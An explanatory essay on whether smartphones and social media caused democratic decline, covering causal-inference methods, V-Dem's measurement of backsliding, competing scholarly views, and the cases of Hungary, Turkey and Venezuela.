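# Whether technology caused democratic decline, and what the record teaches about forecasting AI's effects

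## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Democratic decline, also called backsliding or erosion, is a country's lasting loss of free elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive. Most measures of democracy show such losses spreading since the early 2000s. Over the same period, people began using the internet on their phones and arguing about politics on social media. Scholars still disagree about whether the technology caused the political change. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because people often base predictions about AI's effect on politics on what they think the internet did.

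The argument began with a coincidence of dates. By the surveys in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, 77 percent in November 2016 and 91 percent in 2026. ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the share of the world's population online at 74 percent. Meanwhile Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the V-Dem project in Gothenburg, counted 12 countries moving toward autocracy in 2005 and 44 in 2025. (Our World in Data (2022) also finds a substantial decline, though an uncertain and limited one.)

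The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the coincidence famous. In *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, Haidt (2022) compared the United States to Babel after the tower fell. In *Did smartphones break the world as we knew it?*, Tamm (2025) conjectured that smartphones caused democratic backsliding, populism, falling birth rates and the ageing of political leaders, all of which Tamm dated to about 2015.

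The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the most careful version of the argument from timing. In *It's the Internet, Stupid* (2025), he listed nine common explanations for the rise of populism and settled on the internet "by process of elimination". Unemployment was far worse in 1933 and inflation far worse in the 1970s. Racial resentment cannot explain much in Poland, which is ethnically homogeneous and had a populist government for eight years. Bad city government and quarrels over culture are decades old. On his account, only the internet arrived at the right moment in so many countries at once.

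Elimination works well when the list of possible causes is complete and each cause acted alone. Fukuyama grants that all nine causes played some part, which weakens the method. If an old grievance and a new medium produced populism together, the medium explains why populism rose when it did, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that social media broke democracy can mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for a modest version to support a bold one.

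- The attitude claim: using the technology changed what some people think or feel about politics.
- The trend claim: because of the technology, a whole country became more polarized, more populist or less democratic than it would otherwise have been.
- The main-cause claim: the technology accounts for most of that national change.

Suppose hostility between parties in some country rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and would have risen by 17 points without social media. The attitude claim and the trend claim are then true, and the main-cause claim is false. The attributable share, meaning the part of the change that would not have happened without the technology, is 3 points out of 20, or 15 percent. The attitude claim can also be true alone if social media makes some people more hostile and others less, and the two effects cancel out.

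Fukuyama argues that technology is the main cause of populism. Haidt's *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy* makes a more cautious claim about polarization, that social media is an important cause but perhaps not the primary one. The same distinction comes up in research on adolescents. In the World Happiness Report (2026), researchers separated whether social media harms its users from whether its spread was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression after the early 2010s. A product can be harmful without having caused a particular historical trend.

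### The chain from a phone to a parliament

The claim that technology was the main cause of democratic decline usually rests on five steps. People get access to the technology, which exposes them to political material they would otherwise have seen less often or not at all. The exposure changes their attitudes, the attitudes change their votes, and the votes bring to power people who weaken institutions such as courts, electoral commissions and a free press.

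The effect can shrink at every step. Suppose that a new mobile network leads 50 of every 100 adults in a region to see more political posts, that 10 of those 50 come to dislike the governing party more, and that 2 of the 10 change their vote. The network has changed 2 votes in 100, which can remove a government in a close election but not in a lopsided one. A change of government damages democracy only if the winners then attack the courts or the press and succeed.

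Most studies test a single link. An experiment that takes people off Facebook for a month tests whether exposure changes attitudes. A study of towns that got broadband early may connect access to votes without showing what happened in between. On the step from attitudes to institutions, *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from 53 countries in which more hostility between parties went along with more backsliding. This correlation doesn't establish that hostility causes backsliding, because a government that attacks its opponents may well produce hostility too.

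Technology could also damage democracy without affecting the ordinary voter. Haidt cited the congressional hearings on the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol as evidence that Donald Trump's tweets summoned the crowd, and noted that far-right groups used several platforms to coordinate. A few thousand people can mount such an attack without any shift in average opinion, so a survey of typical users would miss this effect.

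### Why two rising lines prove little

Measuring what social media did to a country would require comparing it with the same country over the same years without social media. Researchers call that second history the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because a person or society either has the technology or does not. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that scientists call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and that every method of studying causes is a way around it. The strength of a causal claim therefore depends on how well its comparison approximates the counterfactual.

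A chart of two trends does not show what would have happened without the technology. Smartphone ownership rose almost every year after 2010, and so did the average age of Europeans. Any two things that rise steadily over fifteen years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

The date when the decline began also depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues place the peak of world democracy in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies. So the decline began either as smartphones were spreading or several years before the iPhone went on sale in 2007. A reply to Haidt from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that many American social and political indicators had been falling for decades before social media and that the recent correlation may be spurious.

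Causation may also run backwards. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found that the most partisan Americans also post the most about politics. This could be because posting makes people partisan or because partisans like to post. Törnberg also found that overall U.S. social media use fell between 2020 and 2024, while V-Dem recorded a steep drop in American democracy in 2025. Defenders of the main-cause claim can answer that the damage outlasts the cause, and they may be right. But if the claim is compatible with democracy declining both when social media use rises and when it falls, then a decline that coincided with rising use was never much of a test of it.

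More correlations do not solve this. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles. The team summarized it in The Conversation's *Is the global decline in democracy linked to social media?*, reporting more benefits in emerging democracies, more harm in established ones, and no simple yes-or-no answer. A second team later repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed the pattern. Commenting on that result in the Max Planck Society's *Digital media*, Lisa Oswald said that "What causes what?" remains the urgent question.

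### Measuring how much partisans dislike each other

Much of the evidence concerns affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward other parties. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a party or group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* quotes the wording that the American National Election Studies use for public figures. A rating above 50 means that respondents feel "favorable and warm" toward the person, and a rating of 50 means that they don't feel "particularly warm or cold".

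In an invented country with two parties of equal size, the Reds and the Blues, the average Red voter rates the Reds at 75 degrees and the Blues at 30, a gap of 45. The average Blue voter rates the Blues at 70 and the Reds at 45, a gap of 25. Affective polarization in this country is the average of the two gaps, 35 degrees. It would rise whether people warmed to their own side or cooled toward the other.

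When there are more than two parties, a voter's score is a weighted average of the gaps between her rating of her own party and her ratings of the others. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, weight each rival party by its number of supporters. For example, a voter might rate her own party at 80, a rival with 30 percent of supporters at 50, and a rival with 10 percent at 20. The gaps are 30 and 60, and the larger rival counts three times as much, so her score is 37.5.

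They calculated that the average gap in the United States was 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. Whether that 28.9-degree rise is large depends partly on how much people already differed from one another, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. The SD in 1978 was 26.7 degrees, so the rise was 28.9 divided by 26.7, or 1.08 SD. Researchers report effects in SDs so that they can compare studies that used different questions and scales.

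### Four ways to stand in for the missing history

The simplest test is to compare trends across countries. Suppose that internet use rose by 60 percentage points in both country A and country B, while affective polarization rose by 10 degrees in A and fell by 5 in B. This would rule out the claim that rising internet use always leads to a large rise in polarization, whatever else is going on. The internet may still have raised polarization in B, where it might otherwise have fallen by 12 degrees. Such comparisons can refute sweeping claims, but they measure effects poorly because countries differ in so many other ways. Boxell and colleagues warn that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes, especially when the possible causes tend to move together.

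Difference-in-differences narrows the comparison, usually to places within one country. It compares the change over time in places that got the technology with the change in places that did not. Here is an invented case, with the vote share of a populist party:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that got broadband | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Towns that did not | 12% | 15% | +3 points |

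The estimated effect of broadband is 6 minus 3, or 3 points. The two groups of towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without broadband both would have changed by the same 3 points. If the phone company wired the suburbs first, and the suburbs were turning populist anyway, the estimate is wrong. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years.

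Researchers can also run a placebo check, repeating the analysis where the technology could not have had an effect. In an example from outside politics, ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) reports that access to the iPhone cut births by an estimated 4.5 to 8 percent among American women aged 15 to 19. To test whether good mobile coverage, and not the phone, made the difference, the researchers applied the same design to Verizon and Sprint, which had strong networks but at first no smartphones. While only AT&T had the iPhone, coverage by Verizon and Sprint had no effect on births. A check like this gives a trend claim stronger support than a coincidence of dates.

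The researchers then scaled up their estimates and attributed a third to a half of the fall in American fertility from 2007 to 2011 to the iPhone. That step also assumes that the gap between places with more and less access shows the phone's effect on the whole country. Difference-in-differences subtracts any change the two groups share. If early broadband changed national television or party strategy, and so changed politics in towns without it too, the estimate leaves out that part of the effect.

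Sometimes the places that got the technology differ too much from the rest for a direct comparison. Researchers can then use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects access to the technology but can affect the outcome only through that access. Suppose hills make phone masts expensive. In flat districts, 70 percent of people have mobile internet and the populist party wins 22 percent of the vote; in hilly districts, the figures are 50 percent and 20 percent. The 20-point difference in access goes with a 2-point difference in votes, so each point of access adds a tenth of a point to the populist vote.

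The method assumes that hills affect votes only through internet access. If hilly districts are also poorer, and poverty affects votes, the method attributes some of poverty's effect to the internet. The division also magnifies small errors. If something else caused 1 point of the 2-point difference in votes, the true effect is half the estimate. The estimate applies to places where terrain determines who gets a signal, and those places may not resemble a capital city.

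A randomized trial creates its own comparison group. Suppose researchers recruit 1,600 Facebook users and pay 800 of them, chosen by lot, to leave the platform for four weeks. Afterwards, the average gap between users' ratings of their own party and the other party is 30 degrees among those who left and 32 among those who stayed. Because chance decided who left, the groups should have been alike on average in everything else, so the estimated effect of leaving is a fall of 2 degrees. With an SD of 25 degrees, that is 0.08 SD. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that trials rest on assumptions too. If the angriest users refuse to stay away and drop out of the study, the two groups are no longer alike.

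With 800 people in each group, the margin of error is about 2.5 degrees either way, so the data fit anything from a fall of 4.5 degrees to a rise of 0.5. Because that range includes zero, this is a null result, meaning an estimate that cannot be told apart from zero. It rules out only effects outside that range, such as a fall of more than 4.5 degrees, or 0.18 SD. Readers who take "no significant effect" to mean "no effect" are mistaken, because a fall of 3 degrees is still possible.

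Haidt also complains that scientists assume no harm until they see strong evidence of it, and that a study takes a couple of years to produce, by which time the platform has changed. The complaint is fair, but slow research can miss a benefit as easily as a harm.

Even a very precise trial only compares people who spend a month off a platform with people who stay on it, in a society where nearly everyone else still uses it. The main-cause claim is about a society that never had the platform. People who leave may still hear about quarrels on it from friends who stayed (spillover), and attitudes that took ten years to form may not fade in four weeks (hysteresis).

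## Four views of what the internet did to democracy

No one can observe what would have happened to democracy without the internet, so people who have read the same studies still disagree about what they mean. Some hold that the platforms did serious damage. Others think the platforms are a minor cause and a convenient scapegoat. A third view is that the effect depends on the country, and some researchers doubt that current methods can answer the question for a whole society. The same researcher's work can support more than one of these views. Stephan Lewandowsky and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, for instance, helped write both the 496-article review that many pessimists cite and the paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues on why such evidence is so hard to interpret.

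### Haidt and Lewandowsky: the platforms did serious damage

Haidt blames changes that social media companies made from 2009 onward, rather than the internet itself or early social media. Until 2009, Facebook showed people their friends' posts with the newest at the top. That year Facebook added the "Like" button and Twitter added "Retweet", and in 2012 Facebook's own "Share" button reached smartphones. The buttons produced data on what people responded to, and Facebook built algorithms to show each user whatever was most likely to get another response. Later research found that posts stirring anger at the other side were among the most shared.

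In Haidt's account, this turned posting into a game played in front of strangers. A lucky post could make someone famous for a few days and a blunder could draw heavy abuse, so people adjusted what they wrote. Haidt compares the new tools to dart guns, because a cruel tweet hurts without killing, and estimates that Facebook and Twitter handed out about a billion of them between 2009 and 2012.

A few people make most of the attacks online. Haidt cites eight studies by the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that being online let a small aggressive minority attack many more victims, and that other people withdrew from political discussion. It did not make most people more hostile. Haidt also cites a survey of 8,000 Americans by the group More in Common, in which the most left-wing 8 percent and the most right-wing 6 percent shared more political content than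 anyone else. In the previous year, 70 percent of the left-wing group and 56 percent of the right-wing group had shared some.

Haidt argues that the damage to democracy comes from how institutions react to social media. In his view, social capital (wide networks of people who trust one another), strong institutions and shared stories hold a large democracy together, and social media weakened all three. Professors, journalists and party officials grew afraid of activists on their own side and stopped objecting to bad ideas, which then became policy. He calls this "structural stupidity". One of his examples is David Shor, a progressive analyst who in 2020 tweeted a link to research suggesting that violent protests in the 1960s had cost Democrats votes. Shor soon lost his job, though his employer denied that the tweet was the reason. On the right, Haidt points to death threats that drove out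 local election officials and moderate members of Congress.

Surveys of typical users would miss this kind of damage, as they would miss the January 6 attack, and Haidt's evidence for fear inside institutions is mostly a series of cases. He concedes that cooperation between the parties in Congress had been declining since the 1970s, and that Fox News and the Republican takeover of the House in 1994 made things worse before any of these buttons existed. He argues that the platforms greatly sped up a decline already under way.

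Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist, reached a similar verdict from the research literature. In the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, he said that in mature democracies "social media use causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions". The support for "causes" is limited, since only 24 of the 496 articles in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported causal evidence. The review also tallied effects as good or bad for democracy, which gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one. It can therefore support the claim about polarisation and trust in many places, but it doesn't show how much of any national trend the technology explains.

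According to *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission, platforms earn money from advertising, so they show people whatever keeps them looking. Human attention favors negative, emotional and hostile material, and people who face too much information fall back on what confirms their beliefs and on what others have chosen. This gives content that threatens democracy an advantage that the companies did not intend. The report treats the loss of a common set of facts to argue over as a greater concern than particular false beliefs. It also names inequality, insecurity and distrust as conditions that lead people to look for such content.

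They recommend acting on "minimum viable evidence", which means testing remedies before research has firmly established the harm. Haidt makes a related complaint when he compares Meta to tobacco companies for saying that the science isn't settled. The disagreement is therefore partly about who should bear the burden of proof, a question that research can't resolve.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that hostility between parties fell in several established democracies that adopted the same platforms just as quickly, which is evidence against both men's views.

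### The older causes

The philosopher Dan Williams begins *Scapegoating the Algorithm* by asking which of democracy's problems are new. A 1964 study estimated that about 70 percent of American voters could not say which party controlled Congress. Four analyses by the political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic evidence that belief in conspiracy theories had risen. Williams grants that polarization, trust in institutions, and the role of falsehoods among political leaders do look worse than they did several decades ago, but he traces much of this to changes that began before Facebook.

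After the Democrats embraced civil rights and the Republicans courted white voters who opposed integration, Americans gradually sorted themselves until party lined up with race, religion and place of residence. Losing an election then felt like a defeat for one's whole way of life. Partisan broadcasting grew after 1987, when the Reagan administration ended the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to treat controversial subjects without bias. Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show went national a year later, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in the 1990s. Meanwhile, educated professionals moved toward the Democrats and white voters without degrees toward the Republicans, so many conservatives came to see universities, newspapers and health agencies as belonging to the other side.

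Williams adds that distrust and false beliefs are much more common on the American right, although the platforms do not run separate algorithms for conservatives and liberals. This argument has some force but isn't decisive, because the same feed could do more harm to people who already distrust newspapers than to people who read them.

Other skeptics blame politicians and mass media. Raychoudhury (2022), who had an obvious interest in the matter as Meta's head of research, answered Haidt in *What the Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy and Daily Life*. She cited a study of the 2020 campaign to cast doubt on mail-in voting, in which the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler and colleagues concluded that elites and mass media drove the campaign and that social media played a "secondary and supportive role". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Have the dangers of social media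 been overstated?*, Benkler had already argued in the book *Network Propaganda* that the trouble lies in "asymmetric media structures decades in the making". Fukuyama disagrees, arguing in *It's the Internet, Dummy!* that online algorithms radicalize people far more than Fox News does.

*Bored Apes Play to Type, This Time Online*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a baseball pitch to explain why an old decline might look recent. Mariano Rivera's pitch seemed to swerve just before it reached the plate, but it had been curving all the way, and batters could not see the early part of the curve. The decline of American public life may likewise have begun long before people noticed it. *The Upswing*, by Robert Putnam and Shaylyn Romney Garrett, describes economic equality, political compromise and social ties all weakening since the mid-1960s. This could explain a sudden sense of crisis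 in the United States, but it does less to answer Fukuyama's question of why populists broke through in so many countries at about the same time.

Williams also doubts that media persuade people as easily as Haidt's readers may suppose. He relies on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that most propaganda in history has failed, especially when it contradicted what the audience already believed. People mostly choose what they see, so a link between extreme views and extreme websites may only show that extremists visit them. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare". The social scientist Sacha Altay, whom Williams quotes, says that people do not fall into rabbit holes but "jump in and dig". (Altay is also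 one of the authors of *Fractured Reality*.)

The weak point in this case is its treatment of politicians. Williams and Benkler treat the conduct of elites as an alternative explanation to social media, but Haidt calls Donald Trump the first politician to master the new medium. If platforms changed which politicians succeed, then elite conduct is one of the ways the technology affected democracy. Attributing everything Trump did to "elites" would then understate the effect of Twitter.

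Williams is fairly confident that social media is not the primary driver of America's troubles and very confident that it is not the only one. His view rejects the main-cause claim but is compatible with the trend claim. He thinks blaming the platforms is popular partly because it promises a simple fix. The finding that would most challenge his view is a populist surge in towns that got fast internet early but not in similar towns that got it later. Cable news and party sorting reached both sets of towns, so they could not easily explain the difference.

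### The same tool in different hands

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that in the Second World War the Nazis used radio for propaganda and the BBC used it to support the resistance. In Rwanda, broadcasters incited Hutus to massacre Tutsis, and after the genocide a radio soap opera reduced prejudice between groups in a year-long field experiment.

The internet resembles radio in this respect, but it also lets almost anyone broadcast, which weakens whoever controlled the news before. Under a corrupt government that censors newspapers, people can learn about bribes and organize protests. In a country where professional editors and established parties decided what was respectable, the new broadcasters include populists and cranks. The economists Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya link the spread of mobile internet both to the exposure of corruption and to gains for populists. That would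 explain the split between emerging and established democracies that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found.

This view also helps explain why opinion about the technology changed so sharply. *Considering the assumptions of the technocentric model of democratic flourishing and decay* describes how, around the 2016 American election, commentators went almost overnight from praising social media as a tool of liberation to blaming it for democracy's troubles. Both optimists and pessimists had treated the technology as the decisive cause.

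Williams makes the most provocative version of this argument in an essay for his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition, which also appeared in Public Seminar as *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025). He argues that until recently, wealthy and well-connected people decided what reached a mass audience. They kept out much bigotry and nonsense, but they also neglected views on immigration and crime that many ordinary voters held. He cites the researcher Laurenz Guenther, who found that on such cultural questions the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist one.

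Williams argues that social media removed the gatekeepers. Creators found large audiences for opinions that newspapers had shunned, and politicians noticed. Voters discovered that many other people agreed with them and became more willing to say so. In his account, this mostly happened without deception. He says algorithms make popular content worse than it would otherwise be, but the demand was already there. He dislikes the outcome and suggests that democracy may not survive "too much democracy".

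Williams's argument that the technology revealed discontent more than it created it concerns how the technology works, and it is compatible with a very large effect on elections. Suppose that 20 percent of a country's voters wanted much less immigration in 2005 and 20 percent want it now. In 2005 no party offered it, because no politician knew how many votes it would win. Then social media makes the demand visible, a new party takes it up, and the party wins 18 percent of the vote. No voter has changed her mind about immigration, but the party would not exist without social media, so close to 100 percent of its rise is attributable to social media.

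A better objection is that a feed is a poor measure of public opinion. If a small, angry minority does most of the posting, as Haidt's sources suggest, what looks popular online may be unpopular offline. Williams himself, when arguing against the scapegoaters, cites research that false and inflammatory content has a narrow audience that goes looking for it. Guenther's figures support Williams on immigration and crime, but they don't show that the public always wanted the medieval talk of demons that he also finds online.

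If social media mainly reveals what people already feel, as Williams argues, then rearranging their feeds should not change their feelings much. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that users become less polarized when a platform ranks anti-democratic content lower, which is evidence against his view. The broader claim that the internet's effects depend on the setting is hard to test because it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance the settings in which the internet will help or harm democracy. The claim would then fail if, for example, mobile internet lowered trust in honest governments as much as in corrupt ones.

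### Researchers who doubt the methods

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that some researchers have used experiments on individuals to "rule out" all but small effects on society. Polarization and the spread of rumors arise from people interacting, so the effect on a society need not equal the sum of the effects on its members. In one Facebook trial of a message about voting, most of the extra votes came from the friends of people who saw it. Interactions can also make the total effect smaller than the individual effects suggest, for example if one group's anger prompts another to calm things down.

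They add that hysteresis is a problem for studies of places as well as experiments on people. A platform might start a change that continues after the platform is removed, as a fire keeps burning after the match is taken away. So a small estimate from a trial leaves open the possibility that the damage was large, along with several others, but their argument is not evidence that it was.

Williams concedes that the experiments have limits. In the meantime, he takes their consistently small effects, together with decades of research finding that persuasion is weak, as good reason for doubt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, by contrast, expect trials to understate the effects. They would rather follow climate scientists and epidemiologists, who combine experiments, observation and models because no one kind of study is enough.

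Their position would look much weaker if researchers ran trials on whole communities, let the effects spread between neighbors for a year or more, and repeatedly found about the same effects as in trials on individuals. The difference between effects on individuals and effects on societies would then matter little in practice.

### Where the views part

The holders of these views disagree on five matters that evidence can at least partly settle.

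1. What declined. Haidt is mainly concerned with trust and open argument inside American institutions, Lewandowsky with citizens' trust and polarization, and Williams, in his essay on scapegoating, with falsehood among leaders. V-Dem, by contrast, tracks democratic decline itself, and a study of hostile voters bears on that only if hostile voters help to bring it about.
2. Whether the timing fits. Haidt needs trends to bend after 2009. The Council on Foreign Relations needs a slope that began in the 1960s and simply continued. Data that go back several decades, from countries without an equivalent of Fox News, can help to tell the two apart.
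3. What happened where the internet arrived. Skeptics expect little difference between places that got it early and places that got it late. Lewandowsky expects more distrust and populism in established democracies. Those who stress the setting expect results that point in opposite directions, depending on who controlled the news before.
4. Whether experiments on users answer the question. They are best at testing whether a platform changes its users' minds. Haidt's frightened professor and Williams's newly confident voter would both still be there after a few thousand strangers had spent a month off Facebook, so a null result counts for less against either of them than against the idea that algorithms brainwash people.
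5. Whether the results scale up. A skeptic adds up small effects on individuals and gets a small effect on the country. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that the sum could be several times too low, or could even have the wrong sign.

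## Whether democracy declined, and whether hostile voters are the cause

The internet's possible effect on democracy depends on how far democracy declined, where, and in what respects. Most of the figures people quote come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), which scores the political institutions of 202 countries and territories for years going back to 1789.

### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem's scores are based on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. They answer narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the press, rather than rating how democratic a country is. Each question has a short scale, and V-Dem defines every step on it. On whether an election was free and fair, 0 means that the official result had little to do with what voters wanted, and 4 means that any errors were mostly accidental and made no real difference. Usually five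 to ten experts answer each question about a country, and they often differ by nearly a full step. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are habitually harsh or lenient and gives less weight to those who contradict the rest (V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*).

V-Dem combines these answers with some plain facts into five scores between 0 and 1, which cover the right to vote, whether voters choose the officials who govern, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Electoral Democracy Index is the average of the product of the five scores and their weighted sum. In the sum, clean elections and the two freedoms have a weight of one quarter each, and the other two scores have a weight of one eighth each.

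Suppose a country scores 1 on voting rights and elected officials and 0.9 on everything else. The sum is 0.925, the product is 0.729, and the index is about 0.83. If the government then censors the press and the score for expression drops to 0.5, the sum falls only to 0.825, but the product falls to 0.405 and the index to about 0.62. Because of the product, good elections can't fully make up for a censored press. The Liberal Democracy Index, which supplies most of V-Dem's headlines, adds equality before the law and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

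V-Dem counts a country as declining when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. By that rule, Nord and colleagues counted 44 declining countries in 2025, down from a peak of 50 in 2021. They counted 18 improving countries and reported that 26 percent of the world's people lived in democracies, down from 50 percent in 2005.

India accounts for roughly 18 of the 24 percentage points lost in that last figure, because it has almost 1.5 billion people and V-Dem now classifies it as an autocracy rather than a democracy. V-Dem's count of democracies is also uncertain, with a best estimate of 87 and a margin of error from 74 to 95.

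Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think the project's yearly report overstates the global decline. In a commentary included in the report, they stand by the data but object to the population weighting, the arbitrary cut-offs and the inflated language. Between 2024 and 2025 the world average on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. The main exception was the United States, which fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

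The commentary also separates two kinds of decline that the headline count combines. In the first, elected leaders wear down the press and civic groups while continuing to hold elections. In the second, more recent kind, someone seizes power and cancels elections, as soldiers did in Mali, Niger and Myanmar. A theory about angry voters on Facebook does little to explain military coups.

### Whether the decline is real

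Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, agree with their critics that democracy is eroding in at least some countries. But they doubt that the world as a whole has become much less democratic, because measures that require little judgment have hardly changed. If leaders were successfully rigging the system, they should win more often. Yet ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk.

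Leaders do not seem to be evading term limits more often either. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times, tried to stay on 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed, since governments jailed more journalists after 2000 but murders of journalists fell from about 2008.

Little and Meng suspect that the experts have begun to rate countries more harshly. Newspapers and scholars wrote far more about backsliding in the 2010s, and an expert who keeps reading that democracy is dying may lower a country's score for conduct that would have been acceptable in 1995. They also suggest that phones and social media made undemocratic acts easier to detect and broadcast. If they are right, the internet may have caused part of the measured decline without making countries less democratic.

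Freedom House and Polity, the other well-known ratings, also show an apparent decline. But they can't settle whether the decline is real, because they too rely partly on judgment, as Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues point out in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*.

V-Dem's researchers have tested for this bias in several ways. If experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, but Knutsen and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, as people with rising standards might. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed any, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. This test would miss experts who applied a harsher standard only to new years. The researchers acknowledge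 that their statistical model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter together.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Roughly half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country, those asked about the world first should be more pessimistic about their own country.

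On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), experts who thought about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, and the others at 0.35. The margin of error on the difference runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the prompt had no statistically significant effect. The same prompt did make experts significantly gloomier about restaurants in their country, by 0.08. The researchers conclude that experts can keep their area of expertise separate from their mood. That may be true, but the two estimates are too close together to show that the prompt affected views of restaurants and not of democracy. One more reminder may also have little effect on people who are already pessimistic, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of ten years of headlines.

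V-Dem's researchers have a stronger argument about what to count. Modern autocrats usually keep holding elections but tilt them beforehand by taking over broadcasters, courts and electoral commissions. Knutsen and colleagues note that one of the scales Little and Meng use has seven steps, five of which describe legislatures where the opposition holds no seats. A government can do a great deal of damage before it moves down that scale. Little and Meng also count term limits in a country's favor, although Turkey adopted them under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan while he was concentrating power. Their combined index lacks at least a quarter of its data in 43 percent of cases.

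Little and Meng's best reply is that leaders tilt elections in order to win them, so incumbents should be winning more if subtle methods were spreading and working. They acknowledge that incumbents could also have become less popular for other reasons, cancelling out the effect, but know of no evidence for this.

There is good evidence that democracy eroded seriously in a few dozen countries, mostly in press freedom, civic life and checks on the executive. The evidence for a worldwide decline is much weaker. Phones and social media also spread through the hundred or so countries whose scores barely moved, so getting online can't be enough to bring a democracy down. If the internet did harm, it did so together with something that Hungary had and most other countries lacked.

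### Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela

Hungary has fallen the furthest of the 44 countries now declining, by 0.45 on the liberal index. Nord and colleagues give 2009 as the last year before the decline. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took power in 2010, removed checks on the government, restricted the press and interfered with elections. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018. By the ITU's estimates, about two thirds of Hungarians were online when Orbán took office, though smartphones were still fairly new. The timing therefore fits the internet theory, but it fits other theories just as well, since the 2010 election also followed a severe recession and the disgrace of the governing Socialists.

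The timing is less clear-cut in Turkey. Erdoğan's party came to power in 2002. A referendum in 2010 gave the government more influence over the courts, a purge followed the failed coup of 2016, and another referendum in 2017 put most power in the presidency. Roughly 40 percent of Turks were online in 2010 and nearly 60 percent in 2016, so internet use rose as democracy declined. But the government treated social media as a threat. Protesters used it to organize in 2013, and the authorities blocked Twitter shortly before local elections in 2014.

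Venezuela is the worst fit for the claim that the internet caused democratic decline. Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 and had a new constitution by the end of the year. In 2004 his allies enlarged the supreme court and filled the new seats, and in 2007 his government took a critical television channel, RCTV, off the open airwaves by refusing to renew its license. About 3 percent of Venezuelans were online in 2000 and about 15 percent in 2006. Chávez reached his followers through television, including a weekly show he hosted.

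The case of Chávez shows that a populist can dismantle a democracy without the internet, but it doesn't show that the internet was harmless elsewhere. Nor does one early case explain why so many countries turned at about the same time, which was Fukuyama's question. Still, the three countries have something in common that is unrelated to technology. In each, an elected leader with a large majority or a friendly legislature changed the rules from inside the government.

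### Leaders who act and voters who forgive

The political scientist Larry Bartels thinks this is the usual pattern. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he examined two decades of European surveys and found no populist wave in public opinion. Europeans trusted their politicians and parliaments about as much as before and were about as satisfied with democracy, and they had become somewhat less hostile to immigration. Support for right-wing populist parties had grown only modestly. In Hungary and Poland, he argues, voters elected parties that seemed conventionally conservative, and those parties then used their power to entrench themselves. Hungary's Fidesz won a little over half the vote in 2010, but the electoral system gave it two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution.

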